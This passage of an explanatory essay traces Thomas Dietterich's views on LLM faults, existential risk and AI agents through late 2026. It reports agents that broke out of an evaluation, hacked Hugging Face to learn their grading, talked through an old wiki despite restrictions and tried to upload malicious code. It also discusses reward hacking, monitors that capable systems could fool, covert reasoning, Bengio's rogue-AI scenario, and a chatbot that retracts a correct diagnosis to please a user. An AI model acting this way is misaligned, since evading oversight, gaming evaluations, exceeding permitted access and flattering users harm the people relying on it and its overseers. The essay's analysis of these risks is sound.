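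His last, bolder proposal was that AI systems should watch their human teams for complacency, overconfidence and "hubris", and have the power to halt operations when they detected any of these. Halting is usually the cautious choice, but not during surgery, and he didn't say how a team should handle the system's false alarms. The paper is a short note with no experiments, so it doesn't test whether AI companies could meet the standard it sets. In 2026 he applied the same ideas to incidents involving AI agents.

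### What was wrong with large language models?

By 2023 the most important AI systems were large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. That year Dietterich gave a keynote in Valencia called *What’s wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead*. The summary by atakancetinsoy (2023), in *What’s Wrong with LLMs (Large Language Models)*, a post for BigML, a company where Dietterich was chief scientist, notes that he considered LLMs the first broadly knowledgeable AI systems. But he thought they had serious faults. In the slides for a later version of the talk, *What’s Wrong with Large Language Models* (2024), he listed these:

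- They give false and self-contradictory answers.
- They produce dangerous or offensive text.
- They are expensive to train and run, and their knowledge is hard to update.
- They can't easily show which documents an answer came from.
- They know little about anything that isn't language, such as space.
- They are bad at planning and reasoning, and their conversations can go "off the rails".

He attributed many of these faults to LLMs being statistical models of knowledge bases rather than knowledge bases themselves. For example, if a database lists three business executives in California and one in Oregon, a query for where Karen Lynch works returns "unknown" because she isn't listed. A statistical model of the same database returns California with 75% probability, although the correct answer is Rhode Island.

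Dietterich proposed splitting the work among separate modules. One would handle language, and others would store facts and common sense, remember past events, track the current situation, plan, and reason formally. A supervising module would coordinate them and check the output. The facts would be in a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "this TV station belongs to that company". People could inspect and correct these statements one at a time.

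The stated belief in RBCDSAI's abstract for the talk, *What's wrong with Large Language Models*, is that this design could fix all the shortcomings. The 2024 slides are more modest: they list non-linguistic knowledge as unaddressed and include the caveat that a knowledge graph assumes a single true account of the world, while people disagree about what is true.

In May 2024, Dietterich discussed trustworthy AI with two other researchers for AIhub's *Responsible and trustworthy AI*. He said machine learning could be right perhaps 95% or 99% of the time, but safety-critical uses need something like 99.99999%. Engineers must therefore add other protections, which he said computer science departments don't teach students to do. He did not think LLMs were "fit-for-purpose in high-risk cases". He said their breadth made them exciting but also "inherently untestable", whereas narrow systems are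 easier to test.

He also doubted that LLMs could be made reliable just by measuring their own uncertainty, which limits his earlier research program. When the right answer is unusual, an LLM may confidently give a more common one, a tendency he called "trying to autocorrect the world". He suggested it would be safer to have an LLM propose solutions and a separate program test them.

### Which faults remain in late 2026?

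LLMs have improved greatly without the redesign he wanted. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 of them 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related questions, their average fell to 85.8%. This supports his complaint about testing, because success on one question is too little evidence that a model will get the next one right, even if the two are nearly the same.

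Of Dietterich's criticisms of LLMs, the claim that they reason poorly has aged worst. Kelly and colleagues mention the November 2026 proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced in Lean. The proof is also a major success for the method Dietterich recommended, because the LLM proposed the steps and a separate program checked them.

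His point about non-linguistic knowledge still has some force. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' exam. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which examines 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks, attributes 53% to perception, 41% to inferring things the picture doesn't show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. But people aren't always better. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra beat people on spatial questions about real photographs, with 85.6% against 71.3% on questions about distance thresholds, while people did better than the untuned models on simulated scenes. (The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.)

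These tests measure whether an LLM's answers are correct, not whether it can trace them to sources or update its knowledge cheaply. Both are difficult because LLMs still store facts in the network itself, although many can now also search for information.

### A capable system with the wrong goal

Most of Dietterich's methods are for systems that make mistakes. Neither an anomaly detector nor a competence model would react to a very capable system that is in a familiar situation and succeeding at the wrong goal. Robustness could even make such a system more dangerous, because it would keep pursuing that goal when conditions changed. High-reliability organizations have a similar gap, since an aircraft carrier's crew looks for faults in equipment that doesn't try to hide them. Dietterich's presidential address lists misspecified goals among five problems that robust AI must handle, but he set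 that problem aside to concentrate on errors and gaps in a system's model of the world.

Dietterich did address the danger of wrong goals in his writings. In the slides for *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, he defined a robust system as one that stays safe despite, among other things, "errors in the problem formulation", which would include a wrong goal. In the presidential address he also criticized optimization, the basis of most machine learning, because it "assumes that the optimization objective is correct". He noted that the best solution on paper often lies at the edge of what the rules allow, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Alignment researchers make much the same argument when they warn against maximizing a goal that is slightly off.

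In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, he and Horvitz had also suggested a safeguard. A second process would constantly compare the system's actions with "the core intentions of the designer" and intervene or alert someone if they didn't match. It could detect a wrong goal even when the system was confident and competent.

But the second process needs a correct description of those intentions, and a sufficiently capable system might learn to pass the monitor's checks without doing what the designer intended. Dietterich recognized the first difficulty, telling Kumar that the challenge was "correctly describing how we want the system to behave", and that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "didn't 'go rogue'" but followed its programming. That comparison fits an LLM less well, because its goals come from training rather than written instructions, so it could acquire a goal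 that no one described. His most useful answer to that problem is his organizational proposal from 2018, to keep the technology out of any setting where people can't reliably catch its failures and stop it.

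## Why did he call existential risk a distraction, and what has changed since?

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter that asked AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group that Dietterich's former co-author Dan Hendrycks leads, went further with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the best-known people in the field signed it.

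Dietterich gave his reaction that July in a conversation that AIhub, a website where AI researchers explain their field, published as *AI risks, pause letters and the ensuing discourse*. He made four separate claims:

1. Talk of existential risk is "a distraction and a diversion" from more immediate threats. He said he agreed about this with the linguist Emily Bender and many other critics.
2. Existential threats are very hard to assess. Climate change and synthetic biology could be existential threats too, and he didn't know which was more likely.
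3. The new dangers are deepfakes, cyberattacks and above all social engineering, which means tricking a person instead of breaking into a machine. He did not consider these existential.
4. The two letters were good for the organizations that wrote them, which depend on donors who worry about existential threats.

Dietterich illustrated the third claim with the experience of someone he knew. Criminals told her that they had kidnapped her daughter, and let her speak to "a synthetic daughter". It took about an hour to work out that the voice was fake. Dietterich said he was "stunned" that he hadn't foreseen such things, although he had warned GiveWell about similar deceptions in 2014.

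### Who gained from the letters?

Dietterich divided the people behind the letters into three groups. The first was FLI, which had funded his research eight years earlier. It stood to raise money, and he compared both letters to the fundraising letters he gets from politicians. The second group came from companies such as OpenAI. He said he didn't know these people and found it hard to judge their motives, but he repeated the claim of "many critics" that warnings about distant threats might lead to regulations that keep new competitors out. He put Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the inventors of modern neural networks, in a third group who were "genuinely concerned", and he suspected that the other two groups might be exploiting them.

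A motive doesn't make a warning false, though. People give money to FLI because they fear extinction, so FLI would send out such a letter whether or not the danger was real. The letter is therefore weak evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. If Hinton and Bengio meant what they signed, someone still has to answer their reasons, no matter who else benefits. Sanmay Das, another researcher in the conversation, was just as suspicious of the incentives and didn't put AI on the same scale as nuclear war. But he admitted that when greatly respected colleagues signed, "it does make me question myself".

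The commercial explanation has also become harder to apply to everyone inside the companies. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026) reports both warnings in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but is unpersuaded, for a reason close to Dietterich's. Franzen worries more about people who use AI to hurt other people. It is hard to see how Coxon's resignation would have helped Anthropic's sales. The commercial explanation fits better with Dario Amodei's call, days later, for AI developers to coordinate their pace. A company near the front of the field might well gain from that, though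 this doesn't settle whether Amodei is right.

### How likely, and how distracting?

On the difficulty of assessing the risk, Dietterich said he had learned from ecologists that every species goes extinct, so it's "a matter of when, not if". That is true, but the dispute is about when. If a species lasts a million years on average (a round number for illustration), its chance of dying out in any given decade is about 1 in 100,000. Hubinger's estimate is ten thousand times higher. Nobody can check Hubinger's figure, and Dietterich was right that such numbers are shaky, but that doesn't make the risk small. When estimates differ this much, the sensible response is to study the question, as he and Horvitz had recommended in October 2015.

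In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction diverts attention. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with.

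This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that more public worry about one risk means less about others. It's weaker evidence about legislators and funding agencies, whose time and money are limited. A reply to the extinction statement, published in the magazine Noema, warned that regulators and researchers would neglect mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. It also said that work on those problems could reduce the longer-term risks.

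Any attention the 2023 letters won from governments didn't last long. International AI conferences concentrated on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 summit in Paris, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Donors who worried about superintelligence even paid for Dietterich's own work on systems that fail in ordinary ways.

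### Bengio's argument

Dietterich accepted that Bengio was sincere but didn't discuss his reasons. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay from the months after ChatGPT's release, Bengio acknowledged that some researchers considered the subject a distraction, then made his case step by step.

Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle be as intelligent as a person. A computer that learned as well as people do would overtake them, because it could copy itself onto other computers, pool what the copies learned and read much of the internet. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so once they understand how to build superintelligence, someone could build one that pursues goals on its own. If those goals didn't reliably include human well-being, it might do catastrophic harm. In Bengio's example, a system told to fix climate change designs a virus to kill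 much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and nobody explained clearly enough what counts as harm.

Bengio said that the argument so far shows only that a dangerous system is possible. To explain why that possibility is worrying, he described two ways such a system might be built. Someone might build it on purpose, and a single genocidal person would be enough if the recipe were public and the hardware cheap. Armies and companies might also build it unintentionally, because they compete and may find that more autonomous systems perform better. A system working toward any large goal would then have reason to adopt subgoals, such as getting more computing power.

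He compared this to corporations. Society wants useful products from them, but the instruction it can enforce is closer to "maximize profit while respecting laws", so corporations find loopholes and lobby to change the laws, and the more powerful ones find more loopholes.

Bengio responded to the objection that researchers may learn to align such systems. He said that they haven't yet, that a slight error in a system's goals matters more when the system is much more powerful than people, and that even a perfect method helps only if everyone uses it. He gave no probability, and a reader can accept every step of his argument and still think the outcome unlikely.

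But the argument doesn't depend on who funds FLI, and it is closer to Dietterich's own views than his 2023 remarks suggest. In his Edge essay, he too had said that the danger arises when someone gives autonomy and resources to what a machine has built. He had also listed finding security flaws and manipulating people as immediate threats, to be worried about instead of existential risk. Bengio thought a rogue system could also use those abilities to cause an existential catastrophe.

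### Regulation, hype and agents

The evidence for how Dietterich's views developed over the next three years comes from interviews, mostly more of these AIhub conversations, and not from his posts on X. The interviews are informal, so they record his reactions more than finished positions.

In May 2020, Dietterich told AIhub that governments should "regulate behaviours and risks rather than specific technology". He did not take part in AIhub's discussion of regulation in November 2023. He didn't want neural networks banned, for example, just because nobody could explain their decisions yet. The pause letter's halt to training above the level of GPT-4 is a limit on a technology, so it fits badly with this principle, although he didn't give that as a reason for disliking the letter. He wasn't against every pause. When cities were banning face recognition, he said of a proposed moratorium that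 "we probably need that time". In the same conversation he said he saw a race toward artificial general intelligence only inside the companies devoted to building it, and that the real race was to apply existing AI in industry and the military.

By May 2024 he was advising a study of AI safety that Bengio led for the British government. He told AIhub it was about LLMs and whether their output is "socially and ethically acceptable", and didn't mention loss of control. He worried that LLMs don't understand the situation they are in. In one example, a chatbot diagnoses cancer from a patient's records, but when the patient disagrees, it withdraws the diagnosis because it has learned in training to please the user.

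In October 2024, when the press was asking whether the excitement about AI was over, he told AIhub in another conversation that LLMs had "incredible breadth, but shallow understanding" and that nobody knew what their most important use would be. Because new technologies usually take about 20 years to get from the laboratory to big commercial success, he thought it might take nine or 19 more years to find out. He noted that no model had improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but added that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". He was right to be cautious, because his estimate was much too long. Two years later he was talking about "all the software engineers who are using AI to do programming for them".

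In August 2025, Dietterich told AIhub that virtually none of the products sold as AI agents deserved the name. An LLM makes mistakes when it has to keep too much in its short-term memory, so engineers split a job into several LLM calls and chain them together. He considered the result an ordinary computer program with no more autonomy than any other. But he also raised the problem of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers had mostly studied this in single systems. Dietterich imagined two agents hacking each other's rewards until "the whole dynamics blows up", and said people were "just not prepared".

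### The break-ins of 2026

Within a year, agents showed far more autonomy than he had credited them with. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, also describe OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and others that attacked a public software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Anthropic also had incidents.

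Independent investigators from METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarizes their work. Dietterich had imagined something somewhat different, with agents corrupting each other's rewards, whereas many of these agents were working together. But they were after information about their grading, and OpenAI was not prepared.

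People disagreed about what to call it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objected that "rogue" treats software as a person and hides the important issues. Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen made this complaint more sharply in AIhub's November 2026 conversation *"Rogue AI"*, comparing the companies to someone who takes an untrained dog to a playground on a weak leash and, when it bites a child, blames the dog for being wild.

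Dietterich, who spoke first, had accepted the word rogue "in some sense". He meant that a program can become impossible to stop, which has nothing to do with a machine's intentions. He said everyone has had a program that they couldn't kill before it damaged their files, and some old computer viruses are probably still on the internet, dying out only as the last vulnerable machines wear out. He thought it "absolutely possible" for AI systems to build programs like that, which could then persist forever, and said "we will lose control of those things". He added that whether to call this rogue depends on the definition, but that it is "uncontrolled, unstoppable".

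He distinguished such programs from agents that have to contact an LLM to work out what to do next. Whoever runs the LLM can cut those agents off, but it is hard to know which ones to cut off because agents now carry only API keys. These work like passwords, so a service can check that a key is valid but not which agent is using it. Dietterich wants every agent to have a cryptographic identity. In a typical scheme, each agent signs its requests with its own secret key, and the service checks the signature. An operator can then stop a misbehaving agent by canceling its key.

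This would help with agents like OpenAI's, which ran on their maker's own model. It would help much less with a model that anyone can download, because an agent that runs such a model on its own computer, or on a stolen one, needs no one's permission. Dietterich mentioned in 2024 that people had downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 2 about 250,000 times. An agent could also steal another agent's key.

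### Monitoring as the price of agents

Dietterich blamed OpenAI for what had happened, saying it "didn't have very good monitoring" and wasn't properly structured as an organization. He thinks the lesson from decades of safety-critical engineering is that "there is no such thing as automation", because people always have to build a human organization around the machine to watch it and find out how it fails before it causes serious trouble. Waymo had to hire human monitors for its self-driving cars, and programmers who use AI spend their time checking its work. He called fully autonomous agents a "pipe dream" and predicted that consumers won't like agents much, because they won't want to pay for the monitoring.

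The Hugging Face investigation shows how much companies might have to give up. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, and MINT Research notes that the AI agents they used for the analysis repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were too confident. The investigators reached some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. So people can't read everything, and the AI agents that could read it for them aren't reliable yet. To meet Dietterich's 2018 standard of high reliability, companies would have to run far fewer agents, though he didn't go that far in these remarks.

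He also didn't ask why the agents attacked anyone. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, who look for a middle ground between cybersecurity and AI safety, most of the AI safety community saw the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. If that's right, monitoring will get harder as it becomes more necessary. Better monitoring would have helped OpenAI either way, but it won't be enough on its own if the systems learn to hide what they are doing.

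His diagnosis and remedy are nearly the same as in his 2018 paper on high-reliability organizations, but he now thinks loss of control is nearer. In 2015 he pointed out that a programmer can usually stop a program by pressing control-C, and he and Horvitz seemed to consider anything worse remote. In 2026 he spoke of programs that nobody can stop, and he said "will" rather than "might". He still did not predict human extinction. He compared these programs to old viruses that new computers are immune to, which are a nuisance and sometimes a disaster. He also did not retract his claim that existential risk is a distraction.

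### A statement against Anthropic

On November 18, eight days before AIhub published that conversation, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, with Dietterich among the signatories. They accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while it uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and lobbies for "self-serving regulation". By signing, he put his own name to a charge close to the one against AI companies that he had passed on from critics in 2023.

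Dietterich was now signing alongside Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, and the Center for AI Safety, which announced its signature in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). In 2023 he had suspected FLI and the Center for AI Safety of writing letters to raise money, and had described warnings about extinction as useful to both them and the AI companies. Three years later the two organizations were attacking one of those companies just before it sold shares to the public.

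His signature doesn't show that he now shares their fears. The text attributes to Anthropic the warning that self-improving AI could "escape human control", so a person can sign without believing it, because they object that the company doesn't act on its own warning. The signatories include Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Steven Pinker, who has argued for years that it wouldn't.
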